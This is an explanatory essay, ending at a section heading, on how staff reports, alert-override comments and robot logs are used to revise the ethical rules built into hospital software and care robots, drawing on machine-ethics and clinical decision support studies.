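# How staff experience and system logs change the ethical rules built into hospital AI and robots

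## Encoded ethics and the cycle that revises it

Software and robots in hospitals and care homes have ethical choices fixed in their rules, thresholds, weights, written policy or training. These choices are their encoded ethics. For example, the risk level at which a monitor alerts a nurse reflects a judgement about how many false alarms one early warning is worth. A medication reminder that notifies the doctor after a missed dose puts the patient's health ahead of the patient's wish to be left alone. A revision is a deliberate change to these choices, made by people or by an algorithm.

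The nurses, doctors, carers and technicians who work with the system and its patients are often the first to notice that such a choice works badly. The system's log, which automatically records what the system sensed, decided and did and how staff responded, is a second source of evidence. An institution that uses these observations to change the system creates a feedback loop, because the changed system has new effects, which then inform the next change.

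### Machine ethics and its three approaches

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that weigh moral considerations when choosing what to do, and whether to build them at all. In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to avoid bad outcomes; *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a safe autopilot. An explicit ethical agent represents or has learned moral considerations and uses them to choose its actions. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* points out that care robots make decisions with ethical consequences even when nobody designed them to weigh values. A hospital's machines can therefore have a great deal of ethics encoded in them without any of them being explicit ethical agents.

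*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divided the ways of building an explicit agent into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. Wallach and Allen later used the same division in their book *Moral Machines*.

Top-down designers start from a principle and program the machine to apply it. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) describes an early example called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user lists the people an action would affect, rates the pleasure or suffering of each from −2 to +2, and marks the probability of each outcome as low, medium or high (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). Jeremy then calculates which action has the best balance of pleasure over suffering. The arithmetic is impartial, but the user supplies the ratings and may underrate the harm a preferred action would do to others.

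A bottom-up system learns its ethics instead of following rules that people have written. It may try out courses of action and receive a reward for the praiseworthy ones, as Wallach (2009) explains in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, or it may learn from a collection of human moral judgements. Research of this kind has grown quickly since 2020, mostly on toy problems. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found studies in which agents shared food in grid worlds, learned to put rubbish in a bin, or played a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. Most of the algorithms were presented without stating whose ethics they were learning.

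A hybrid system has a fixed framework of values and learns how to apply it. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen had ethics experts score actions on three duties from medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. From the experts' verdicts on four of the 18 possible case profiles, a program inferred a principle that gave the right answer on the other 14. Misselhorn proposes a looser design, a domestic care robot that starts with a list of values and learns from each user's choices how that person ranks them. The line between top-down and hybrid systems is not sharp. Misselhorn regards the Andersons' work as strongly top-down, whereas Tolmeijer et al. (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, class much of it as hybrid.

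Wallach and Allen doubted that purely top-down ethics could work, because calculating from grand theories takes too long for real-time decisions and people's moral intuitions are hard to reduce to one consistent set of laws. The reviewer of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that engineers had already programmed a narrower principle successfully, and that a robot built for one purpose can manage with rules for that purpose. The reviewer seems right about hospital equipment, since a robot that responds to falls doesn't need a general theory of the good. Explicit rules are also easier to revise. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that top-down systems are generally easier to verify, and that the same techniques work on a hybrid that has learned explicit rules. An engineer can edit one rule and check the whole set again, whereas a purely learned policy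 has to be retrained, and the evidence that it now behaves properly is statistical.

### The forms encoded ethics takes

Little of the encoded ethics in an institution carries that label. The most legible form is an explicit rule: if this happens, do that.

An alert threshold is harder to recognise as an ethical rule because it looks like a technical setting. Some patients measure their breathing at home after a lung transplant, and software alerts clinicians when a reading crosses a set level. A more sensitive setting catches more declines early, but nurses also spend more time checking on patients who are well, which leaves less time for other patients.

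Weights play a similar role in a priority score, such as a formula that ranks patients for a donor organ by medical urgency, expected benefit and time waited. In an example from Misselhorn, changing one weight reverses the decision even though the patient's situation stays the same. A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, and the likely complications are not too serious. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy and −1 each for avoiding harm and doing good. Continuing to persuade the patient scores −1 for autonomy and +1 each for the other two. With equal weights, persuasion scores higher, by 1 to 0. If the weight on autonomy is doubled, acceptance scores higher, by 2 to 0.

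For a tool built on a language model, the encoded ethics may be a policy written in ordinary prose, such as an instruction to stop answering questions and urge a call to the emergency number when a patient mentions chest pain. Anyone on the ward can read the policy, but it is hard to predict how the model will apply a reworded sentence without testing it. Learned preferences are the hardest form to read because they are spread across the numbers that training produced. Developers revise them by supplying different examples or rewards.

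### Once round the cycle with a care robot

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through the case of a prototype robot from a project called ALMI. It is a wheeled machine with an arm, meant to support a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, and the project settled its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One of its rules, in plain words, is that a robot that finds a person on the floor calls for help unless the person refuses. The "unless" clause is a defeater: it states when a rule does not apply and what to do instead. Here the rule protects the person's safety and the defeater protects the person's autonomy. (A formal version exists, in a small language made for such rules.)

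The defeater in the first draft applied whenever the person did not assent to a call. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never have called for help for the people who needed it most. Calinescu and colleagues show how a logic tool finds this flaw before any robot works with patients. Suppose, though, that a care home had used the robot without fixing the flaw.

*Observing* comes first. The log records a person on the floor, a question asked, no assent and no call. A carer walks in, finds the resident unconscious and rings for an ambulance. This is an override, since she reversed the system's decision, and she files a report. *Interpreting* is difficult because the log could contain the same entry if the resident had said no, had fainted, or had said yes and the speech recogniser had missed it. If the recogniser failed, the rule is sound and the software needs repair. The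 carer's account is needed to show that the rule itself was at fault.

Somebody then *proposes* a change. Calinescu and colleagues suggest counting a refusal only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and check for an answer. But a deaf resident who does not hear the question may now get an ambulance he would have declined.

*Testing* covers the new wording, the other rules it might conflict with, and the machine that has to carry it out. Calinescu and colleagues give an example of testing the machine. In one model of the robot, engineers had let it finish its current task before turning to an emergency. An automated check produced a run in which the robot stopped fetching ingredients too late to call within the four minutes allowed. *Approving* means that a person with the authority to accept the change does so, including the risk to the deaf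 resident. *Releasing* can be quick because the rule sits in a guardrail, which engineers can update without retraining the rest of the robot. The guardrail checks the robot's actions while it runs and blocks or changes those that break a rule.

When the home *observes again*, conditions have changed because the robot now calls more often. Staff may arrive sooner or start to treat its calls as noise, and a lonely resident may learn that staying silent brings company. The new log therefore records behaviour that the revision helped to cause.

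Change control is the procedure for proposing, testing, approving and releasing a revision, and for withdrawing it if necessary. The process that Calinescu and colleagues describe includes much of this and returns to earlier stages whenever a later one exposes a problem, but it ends when the robot is deployed or the project is cancelled. They list adapting to changing norms after deployment as an open challenge.

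### Why designers expect to revise

Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances", and conclude that it is hard to say when a rule set, with all its defeaters, is sufficient. Wallach allows an exception for simple applications, where designers can anticipate every situation. But the first draft of the rule for a fall in a bedroom missed the case of an unconscious patient, even though such a fall might seem simple enough to qualify.

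Even a rule that covered every case could go out of date, because values change. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel wrote in *Design for value change* (2018) that people who design technology around values had paid little attention to how those values shift once the technology is in use. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of change. A new value can emerge, as sustainability did in the twentieth century. An existing value can become relevant to a technology that had not seemed to involve it, as health did for wind turbines once neighbours complained of the noise. Priorities can shift, as when car makers who had designed mainly for the people inside the car began to give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists. The meaning of a value can change, as when privacy came to be about data more than rooms.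 And a value can stay the same while its specification changes, as animal welfare did when the European Union outlawed battery cages.

Each kind has a plausible counterpart in care. A home that installs the robot to prevent injury may find that residents object more to the camera than to the risk of falling, or a regulator may change what counts as valid consent. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) observes that context, and therefore the right interpretation of a value, can change from one decision to the next, while the goals of the people involved change over longer periods.

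Since nobody can foresee all of this, Van Der Weij and colleagues want monitoring and redesign to continue over a technology's whole life. They also recommend designing for change. People can reconfigure an adaptable design, such as the robot's separate guardrail. A flexible design gives people several ways to use it without altering it, like a thermostat with a manual control. A value-robust design stays good enough under several different rankings of values, even if that means it isn't the best under today's. These aims can conflict, because engineers sometimes make a device technically robust by removing the options that would have let people adapt it.

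The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises van de Poel's account of AI systems, in which a value counts as embedded only if designers intended it and the system realises it in practice. If a value is intended but not realised, somebody has to change the design or the way people use the system, which connects embedded values to the feedback loop. By that test, the first fall rule did not embed safety, even though its designers intended it to, and the carer who rang for the ambulance was providing what the system did not.

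Van Der Weij and colleagues distinguish the values people happen to hold from values backed by moral reasons, and design should follow the latter. This distinction matters whenever institutions use logs. If staff on a night shift stop responding to the robot's calls, the log shows that their practice has changed, but this doesn't settle whether the rule should change too, because the shift may simply be short of staff.

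### Locked and adaptive systems

A locked system changes only through approved releases. Between releases, it treats the same situation the same way, however much experience it gathers. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour in use. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, made this distinction in a 2019 discussion paper on software that counts as a medical device. The products it had authorised until then were typically locked before marketing. After an adaptive algorithm has learned from use in the field, it may give a different output from the one the FDA originally cleared for the same inputs.

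The locked fall robot waits the same time for every resident before calling, until somebody releases a new version. An adaptive robot might learn that one resident always waves it away and start to wait longer for him. A committee may have approved the learning procedure that led to the longer wait, but not the wait itself.

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that a system should revise its ethical preferences as it learns more about the people around it, but only within limits fixed by law and safety rules. Designers would specify how the system acquires and updates preferences but leave many of the preferences themselves open. This is a research agenda built around an imagined environmental drone, and nobody has yet tried it on a ward. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control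 Plan* (2025), medical device manufacturers can take a middle course by describing planned changes in advance and having them reviewed along with the product. There is still disagreement about which arrangement is safer.

### Where the evidence comes from

Very little of the evidence on revision comes from explicit machine ethics in real institutions, because hardly any is in use there. Tolmeijer et al. found that over half of the projects they surveyed had no evaluation or only an informal one, and that fewer than 17 per cent let users give feedback. Without such feedback, a cycle of revision can hardly begin. Misselhorn wrote in 2024 that versatile, butler-like care robots existed only as prototypes.

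*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2026) reviews 93 AI systems for remote monitoring and assisted living. Only four had reached sustained use, including the lung-transplant software, and all four leave decisions about care to people. Sixteen of the 93 had a robot body, and none of those had got beyond a pilot. The review excludes robots that are separate from a monitoring system, so its findings don't cover healthcare robotics as a whole. It does mention ElliQ, a companion robot that reached the market by avoiding diagnosis and treatment. Simple decision logic remains common even in recent work, with 24 of the 44 systems from 2024 to 2026 using rules and thresholds.

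The rest of the evidence has to come from other kinds of system. Clinical alerts provide the most data on overrides because hospitals can count how often staff dismiss them, but their ethics is only implicit in the threshold that triggers them. Organ allocation formulas have published weights and a long record of revision, though committees take years to revise them. Language-model tools change much faster but have a shorter history. Robot prototypes contain explicit rules but haven't had years of ordinary use. A finding about how nurses dismiss a sepsis alert therefore applies to a fall robot's refusal clause only by analogy, and each such analogy must be justified separately.

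## What staff reports and logs record, and what they can show

A clinical alert appears when a patient's data meet the conditions of a rule, such as a low potassium level in someone taking a heart drug. When a nurse or doctor overrides it, the software stores the time, the rule and the patient. It stores a reason only if someone enters one, and staff often enter nothing useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covered about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Staff selected no reason for 37.7 per cent of them. The most common menu choice, "physician approved override", records that a physician approved the override but not why. Staff typed a reason for fewer than one override in 200, and 68 per cent of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

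A menu of override reasons written for a specific alert produces better answers, though they still need interpreting. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert about blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease fired 1,243 times, and users overrode it 742 times. For 283 of those overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", which postpones the decision without disagreeing with the alert. The 98 typed comments are more informative. Some users disagreed with the recommendation, some said their patient couldn't tolerate the drug, and others thought the decision belonged to another doctor.

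### Cranky comments and broken rules

A student researcher reviewing alert overrides at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, found that some of the comments staff had left were furious. The people who maintained the alert rules had not been reading the comments. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) then tested whether such comments could expose faulty rules. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules showed staff at least one alert, and 120 of these had at least ten comments. For each of the 120, one reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments (4,868 in all) and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the conclusion about each rule.

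A rule counted as broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic, and as improvable if it worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. Sixty-two rules were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 were sound. The 75 broken or improvable rules made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use, and the true share may be higher because nobody examined the rules with few comments.

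The comments often pointed to the cause of a faulty alert. One rule warned of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the repair, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software filed that drug under a different class. A third prompted staff to order blood tests for all patients on cyclosporine because it lacked a defeater, an exception for those who used the drug only as eye drops.

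Few hospitals can read everything, so Aaron and colleagues also tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules to put the faulty ones first.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments containing "cranky" words or punctuation | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments flagged by a trained word-based classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

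The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A random order would put 12 or 13 faulty rules in the top 20. Ranking rules by their number of comments did worse than that, probably because staff also use the field for ordinary clinical notes. Tone was a much better guide than the number of comments. The classifier beat the word list only slightly, and it needed a person to label ten comments for every rule, so the hospital group dropped it. Comments averaged 25 characters, and the team found it could read all of them every day with the cranky ones highlighted.

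These results come from one institution, and a rule counted as "broken" after a single misfire. More importantly for encoded ethics, "broken" describes whether a rule fired correctly, not whether it was ethical. An alert that fired when it was supposed to would have counted as sound even if its threshold took up far too much nursing time for each early warning.

### Ratings

Clinicians write override comments in the course of getting past an alert. In *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) compared these comments with ones sent through a channel built for complaints. At Mass General Brigham (the renamed Partners group) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, every alert carried a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking a face opened a window for a comment, which went straight to the team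 that maintained the alerts. The two sites collected 2,639 of these rating comments and 623,270 override comments. Rubins and colleagues give the period as 30 months, although their dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41.

Few of the 47 million alerts that fired drew a comment. At Mass General Brigham, staff left an override comment on 1.8 per cent of alerts and a rating comment on 0.009 per cent. Staff rated alerts by clicking a face, and 59 per cent of ratings there were negative, compared with 80 per cent at Vanderbilt. A frown without a comment was useless, because the team couldn't tell whether the user disliked the alert or the whole record system. But the rating comments had a higher proportion of usable complaints than the override comments, and they arrived at once. When one site accidentally released an alert about a class of antidepressants that fired for every adult patient,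 staff clicked frowning faces within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the rule within four hours, but it had already fired in 2,042 encounters.

The other cases took more investigation. One team followed up a single comment, "already received beta blocker", and found a drug list that again lacked carvedilol. Correcting the list cut that alert's firings by 97 per cent. Staff complained constantly that a set of sepsis alerts was firing for patients without sepsis. The team concluded that the main fault was the display, which didn't explain what had triggered the alert, and rewrote the text. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians reportedly found them better. At a small community hospital, an alert kept prompting doctors to assign patients to a "primary team", although the hospital had no such teams. The hospital's managers agreed to switch it off.

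Mass General Brigham's team spends about an hour and a half each working day reading all this. Some of it was never meant for them. Staff typed passwords into the comment box, as well as instructions such as "please discuss with patient" for colleagues in the scanning department, who would never see the comments.

### Language models as readers of comments

A language model might do some of the reading if that is the bottleneck. Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, tried this on 778 comments from Stanford Hospital, where an alert called doctors and nurses together whenever a risk score suggested a patient was deteriorating. After removing uninformative entries, they had 357 comments on why the patient was getting worse and 203 on what the team did about it. GPT-5 and a human coder separately sorted each comment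 into categories that clinicians had drawn up.

Jeong and colleagues measured agreement between the model and a human coder with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a trial sample with a bare instruction, kappa was 0.67 for the medical reasons and 0.42 for the team's actions. Telling the model what role to play and where the comments came from raised kappa for the team's actions to 0.73. On the full set, kappa reached 0.76 and 0.78 after the model and the coder discussed their disagreements on a fifth of the comments. Both adjusted their reasoning during that discussion, so the final figures partly measure negotiated agreement. Agreement was far lower when the researchers uploaded the comments as a spreadsheet instead of pasting them as text.

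The model's task was to sort comments by subject, not to find faulty rules or moral objections, although some comments would have been relevant to both. Fifteen recorded a discussion of the goals of care, and one noted that the team had started comfort care after talking with the family. A model that reliably found such comments could save an ethics committee a lot of reading, but a person would still have to check the chart to find out what had happened.

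### Incident reports, ethics consultations and interviews

Staff can file an incident report about an event that triggered no alert and describe it in their own words, but only if they recognise that something has gone wrong. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems had captured known cases of patient harm. Hospitals had missed half of them, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events* (2025). An earlier report, from 2012, had put the figure at 86 per cent, as TechTarget notes. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that in 46 per cent of the missed events, staff hadn't considered what happened to be harm. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to improvements, according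 to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

These figures cover harm of every kind, and very little of it will have involved ethical rules built into machines. An ethical failure may be even easier to miss. If a robot ignores a resident's refusal and the resident isn't physically harmed, a carer may see nothing to report. Fear of blame also keeps people quiet, which is why safety teams in aviation and other safety-critical industries usually keep their information away from managers who discipline staff (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*). Some institutions have no reporting channel, and where one exists, some groups use it less than others.

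Ethics consultations record the reasons on each side of a disagreement, which overrides leave out. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe a case that one of them handled as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth began refusing his antiretroviral drugs during an unrelated hospital stay. His refusal distressed the nurses, and the thought of forcing him troubled them equally. The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes override a distressed patient and give a life-saving drug, especially when one dose is enough. But this patient would have needed forced doses twice a day, indefinitely, and the treatment could only work in the long run with his cooperation. The consultation produced a distinction between forcing one dose and forcing ongoing treatment that somebody could write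 into a rule, while a medication log would have shown only a series of refused doses.

Consultations are scarce, however. Staff ask for them when they are already uneasy, and only in hospitals that employ an ethicist. Interviews and surveys can reach people who never ask. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers online in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four types of robot. The caregivers rated robots for deliveries and heavy physical work above robots for close personal contact. In answers to open questions, they raised concerns about dependability, human oversight and jobs, and people in different countries interpreted the same concern differently. But the participants were judging types of robot presented in a survey, so their answers are evidence about expectations and can't show how any particular rule works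 on a ward.

### Robot logs and the ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The device would continuously record what the robot sensed and relevant data on its internal state, so that investigators could establish how and why it caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the proposal to robots with explicit ethics and adds that the recorder should also store the successive states of the robot's ethical governor, a type of guardrail, so that an investigator can see why the robot chose wrongly.

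The draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) is less demanding. It lists fields for motors, touch sensors, battery, camera images, sound, text that the robot receives or produces, and a code for the robot's decision together with the reason. But little is compulsory in each record of the robot's operation beyond the time and a checksum. The decision field is optional, so a robot could meet the standard without recording why it acted. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. This suits accident investigations, which need the last few hours of records, but it makes rules harder to revise. If a rule works slightly wrong for months, the device erases the older evidence unless somebody copies it first.

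*Robot Accident Investigation* works through an invented case. Rose, who lives in a retirement complex with an assistance robot, slips while reaching for a high cupboard, and the robot never calls for help. Its black box has no record of the fall, but shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors, that its camera data were faulty, and that it had repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection. The cleaner then mentions that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant, as the complex requires, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. An investigator with only the log might have blamed the fall-detection rule, even though the rule was never triggered.

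The RoboTIPS project, which developed the black box, has also staged accidents with real machines and volunteer actors. RoboTIPS reports one from July 2022 with a care robot. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes another, set in a warehouse. "Paul", wearing powered arm supports, scuffles with "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Later Paul drops a box on his own face. The investigators had not seen the script. The log was decisive in explaining the dropped box, because every reading fell to zero when the device lost power. But the investigators couldn't determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement when Mike fell, which suggested he hadn't, but the muscle sensors had recorded nothing because of a fault that day. Even a complete log could have shown only whether Paul's arm moved,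 so investigators would still have had to ask him whether he meant to push Mike.

### What a single override can mean

The medication reminder notifies a doctor after a missed dose, and its log might contain the entry "notification cancelled by carer, 21:14". The carer may have seen the resident swallow the pill. The doctor may have stopped the drug that morning, and the rule has no exception for that. The resident may be so close to death that the dose no longer matters. Or the carer may have been in a hurry, wanted to avoid the form that follows every notification, or thought that residents with dementia make a fuss and needn't be taken seriously. The entry would be identical in every case, as with the fall robot's log. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes the general point that an override does not necessarily mean fatigue,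 inattention or unsafe care.

Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the entry.

| Explanation | Evidence that points to it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or data error | The chart, a pill count or a witness contradicts what the system recorded | Repair the sensor or data feed |
| Bad rule | The facts were right, and different staff override in the same kind of case | Revise the rule, often by adding a defeater |
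| Justified exception | The rule usually works, but this patient had an unusual feature that matters | Keep both the rule and the freedom to override |
| Haste | Staff respond within a second or two, and override more when alerts or patients per nurse increase | Remove low-value alerts or add staff |
| Workaround | Overrides cluster where the official procedure means a queue, a form or an absent colleague | Fix the procedure |
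| Prejudice | Staff override more often for one group than for another with the same clinical need | Correct the practice and keep these overrides out of any revision |

It makes sense to check the facts first, because they are the easiest to check and an error there makes the other questions moot. The rule's own logic, which Aaron and colleagues examined, comes next. Only an override that passes both checks might reflect an ethical disagreement, and many don't pass. Rubins and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 comments into nine categories. The largest group, 22 per cent, gave a clinical exception, such as a blood pressure that was low but normal for that patient. In 19 per cent the alert had fired inappropriately, in 14 per cent it had reached the wrong person, and in 12 per cent the relevant fact existed only in conversation or free text. None of the categories was a moral objection,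 though Rubins and colleagues were sorting by failures of decision support and weren't looking for one.

For the remaining explanations, investigators can use a test from *Robot Accident Investigation*, which recommends asking of each suspected cause whether the event would have happened without it. If the carer would not have cancelled the notification had there been no form to fill in, the override was a workaround, a way to avoid a procedure that interferes with the work. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* reports that nurses using electronic medicine-dispensing cabinets sometimes use the override function, which skips the pharmacist's check, because of queues or because the written procedures are unclear about when they may. An algorithm that treated these overrides as objections to the pharmacist's check would misinterpret them. Still, a workaround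 can reveal an ethical problem. If patients in pain are waiting while nurses queue, the cabinet's designers have put one kind of safety ahead of prompt relief, perhaps without noticing.

Haste is harder to isolate because it turns into habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alarms can make overriding automatic. Staff then dismiss true alarms too, so an overridden true alarm is evidence of the harm done by earlier false ones. Prejudice can be detected only by comparing log entries for many similar patients, and even then an unrecorded difference in medical need might explain the pattern.

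Sometimes the alert's design causes the misunderstanding. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses arrange an assessment for suicidal patients. It fired when a diagnosis such as depression appeared anywhere in the patient's problem list, rather than only when it was the reason for admission, and it had no button for arranging the assessment. Trying to use the alert would reveal these faults, but a log full of dismissals could make the nurses seem callous.

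### When staff do not override

An institution that studies only overrides will miss cases in which staff should have overridden the machine but didn't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own information should raise doubts. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* comes close to measuring its effects in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, which used a language model to comment on clinicians' notes between July and September 2024. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 encounters. They found 67 of these recommendations in the final notes, and none of those would appear in a list of overrides. The records can't show whether the clinicians were deferring to the model, since some may have favoured the same treatment anyway.

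The same clinicians did not generally defer to the model. They left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of encounters, although its management advice followed local guidelines almost every time. Staff in the same clinic can accept bad advice and ignore good advice, so the override rate, whether low or high, is a poor measure of whether they are exercising judgement.

Nurses have additional reasons to go along. Byrnes and Robinson write that nurses' subordinate position, combined with their long and personal contact with patients, is a source of moral distress, because nurses may see the problem most clearly but have the least authority to act on it. The comments in the logs fit this description. One user in the two-site study wrote "Allowed to give per fellow", and users in Saudi Arabia typed "allowed by doctor". These staff recorded someone else's permission, so their own opinion of the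 alert is unknown. Many hospitals have also considered making staff justify every override of a severe alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists this among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue. It would produce better data on the overrides that occur, but it would presumably also deter some overrides, including justified ones.

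Fear of blame can also lead staff to accept a system's recommendations. *Robot Accident Investigation* cites the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the human operator takes the blame for a failure that was mostly outside their control. If a nurse wrongly overrides a system, the log has her name in it, but if she follows a wrong recommendation, she can say that she did what the system recommended. This is an argument from incentives, and nobody has measured the effect here. Still, it gives institutions a reason to review a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides, much as the physicians did in Kenya.

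### The moral authority of staff judgement

Suppose staff override the system, and checks show that the facts were right, the rule worked as written, and nobody was in a hurry. If experienced staff still think the system did the wrong thing, how much should their judgment count?

There are good reasons to take staff experience seriously. Byrnes and Robinson argue that the duties of healthcare staff have no fixed order of priority. Respect for a patient's wishes usually prevails, but it can give way when the patient's capacity is impaired or the likely harm is grave and irreversible. If they are right, someone has to weigh these duties in each case, and a nurse can see features of the case that a rule written years earlier by people who never met the patient will miss. Staff have also watched similar decisions turn out well and badly. They are a safeguard too, because a mistaken rule will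 cause harm unless someone is free to stop it.

One objection to relying on staff experience is that knowing a patient is different from knowing how much that patient's wishes should count. Byrnes and Robinson doubt that clinicians know the latter, since most have no special training in it and often ask for ethical advice because they are torn. Staff also have their own interests, so a rule that lets a resident refuse a bath may seem more reasonable to them at the end of a long shift. They can pick up conventions from shared experience as easily as insights, and a ward's standards may slip slowly without anyone noticing. The patient may also want something that neither the staff nor the designers would choose.

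Byrnes and Robinson turn these doubts into a dilemma for ethical advice from AI. If staff may disregard the advice, they will follow it only when they already agree, which makes it superfluous. If they must follow it, they will act on it even when it is wrong. The second half of the dilemma is convincing, but the first seems overstated, because people who are free to reject advice can still be persuaded by it or check again. For example, a fall robot that asks "are you sure?" before standing down can lead a carer to reconsider, even if the carer always makes the final decision.

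Staff reports are the best evidence of what happened and what the rule ignored, and a single comment can be enough to reveal a missing defeater, a condition that should override the rule. Staff also offer views on how to rank safety against autonomy, or one patient against another. Their experience is relevant to those rankings, but patients have at least as strong a claim to be heard.

### How stable moral judgements are

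A verdict is also weaker evidence if the same person would have given a different one the next day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's verdicts about kidney allocation changed over time. They showed members of the public, recruited online, pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. There were up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs, changing the order of the patients and their features so that people would be less likely to notice. After excluding those who had answered too few questions, they had 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

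One of the six recurring pairs in the second study was controversial. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years, had one elderly dependant, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited 3, had no dependants, could work 40 hours and was obese. Patient A was favoured in 53 per cent of answers. Boerstler and colleagues defined a participant's stability on a pair as the share of times that person made their more usual choice, so the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. Stability averaged 86 per cent for this pair, so participants went against their usual answer about one time in seven. Results were similar for the other two controversial pairs, but stability was at least 99 per cent on the three uncontroversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

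Difficulty explains the switched answers better than carelessness does. From each person's answers, the researchers estimated how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used the weights to estimate a priority score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often the person switched (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the switching, because people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones on the controversial pairs. For the pair above, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds.

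They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. Fitting a model to only 60 answers causes some disagreement, so even an imaginary participant who applied one fixed rule perfectly scored 89 per cent. Models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent, so by this rough measure one person's sessions, held a few days apart, differed almost as much as sessions from two different people.

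The participants were not clinicians and had nothing at stake, so a transplant doctor with a real patient might answer more consistently. Boerstler and colleagues also didn't test whether the overall result of a survey changes from day to day. It could well be stable even if individuals waver, since random changes of mind tend to cancel out. An institution therefore has a reason to prefer 20 overrides from 20 nurses to 20 from one. It can also put the same anonymised case to the same people twice, a few weeks apart. If they change their minds, the case is probably close, and rewriting the rule to match the latest answer would be a mistake. Repeating the case doesn't reveal a bias that everybody shares, because that bias would affect the answers the same way both times.

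### Weighing cases against principles

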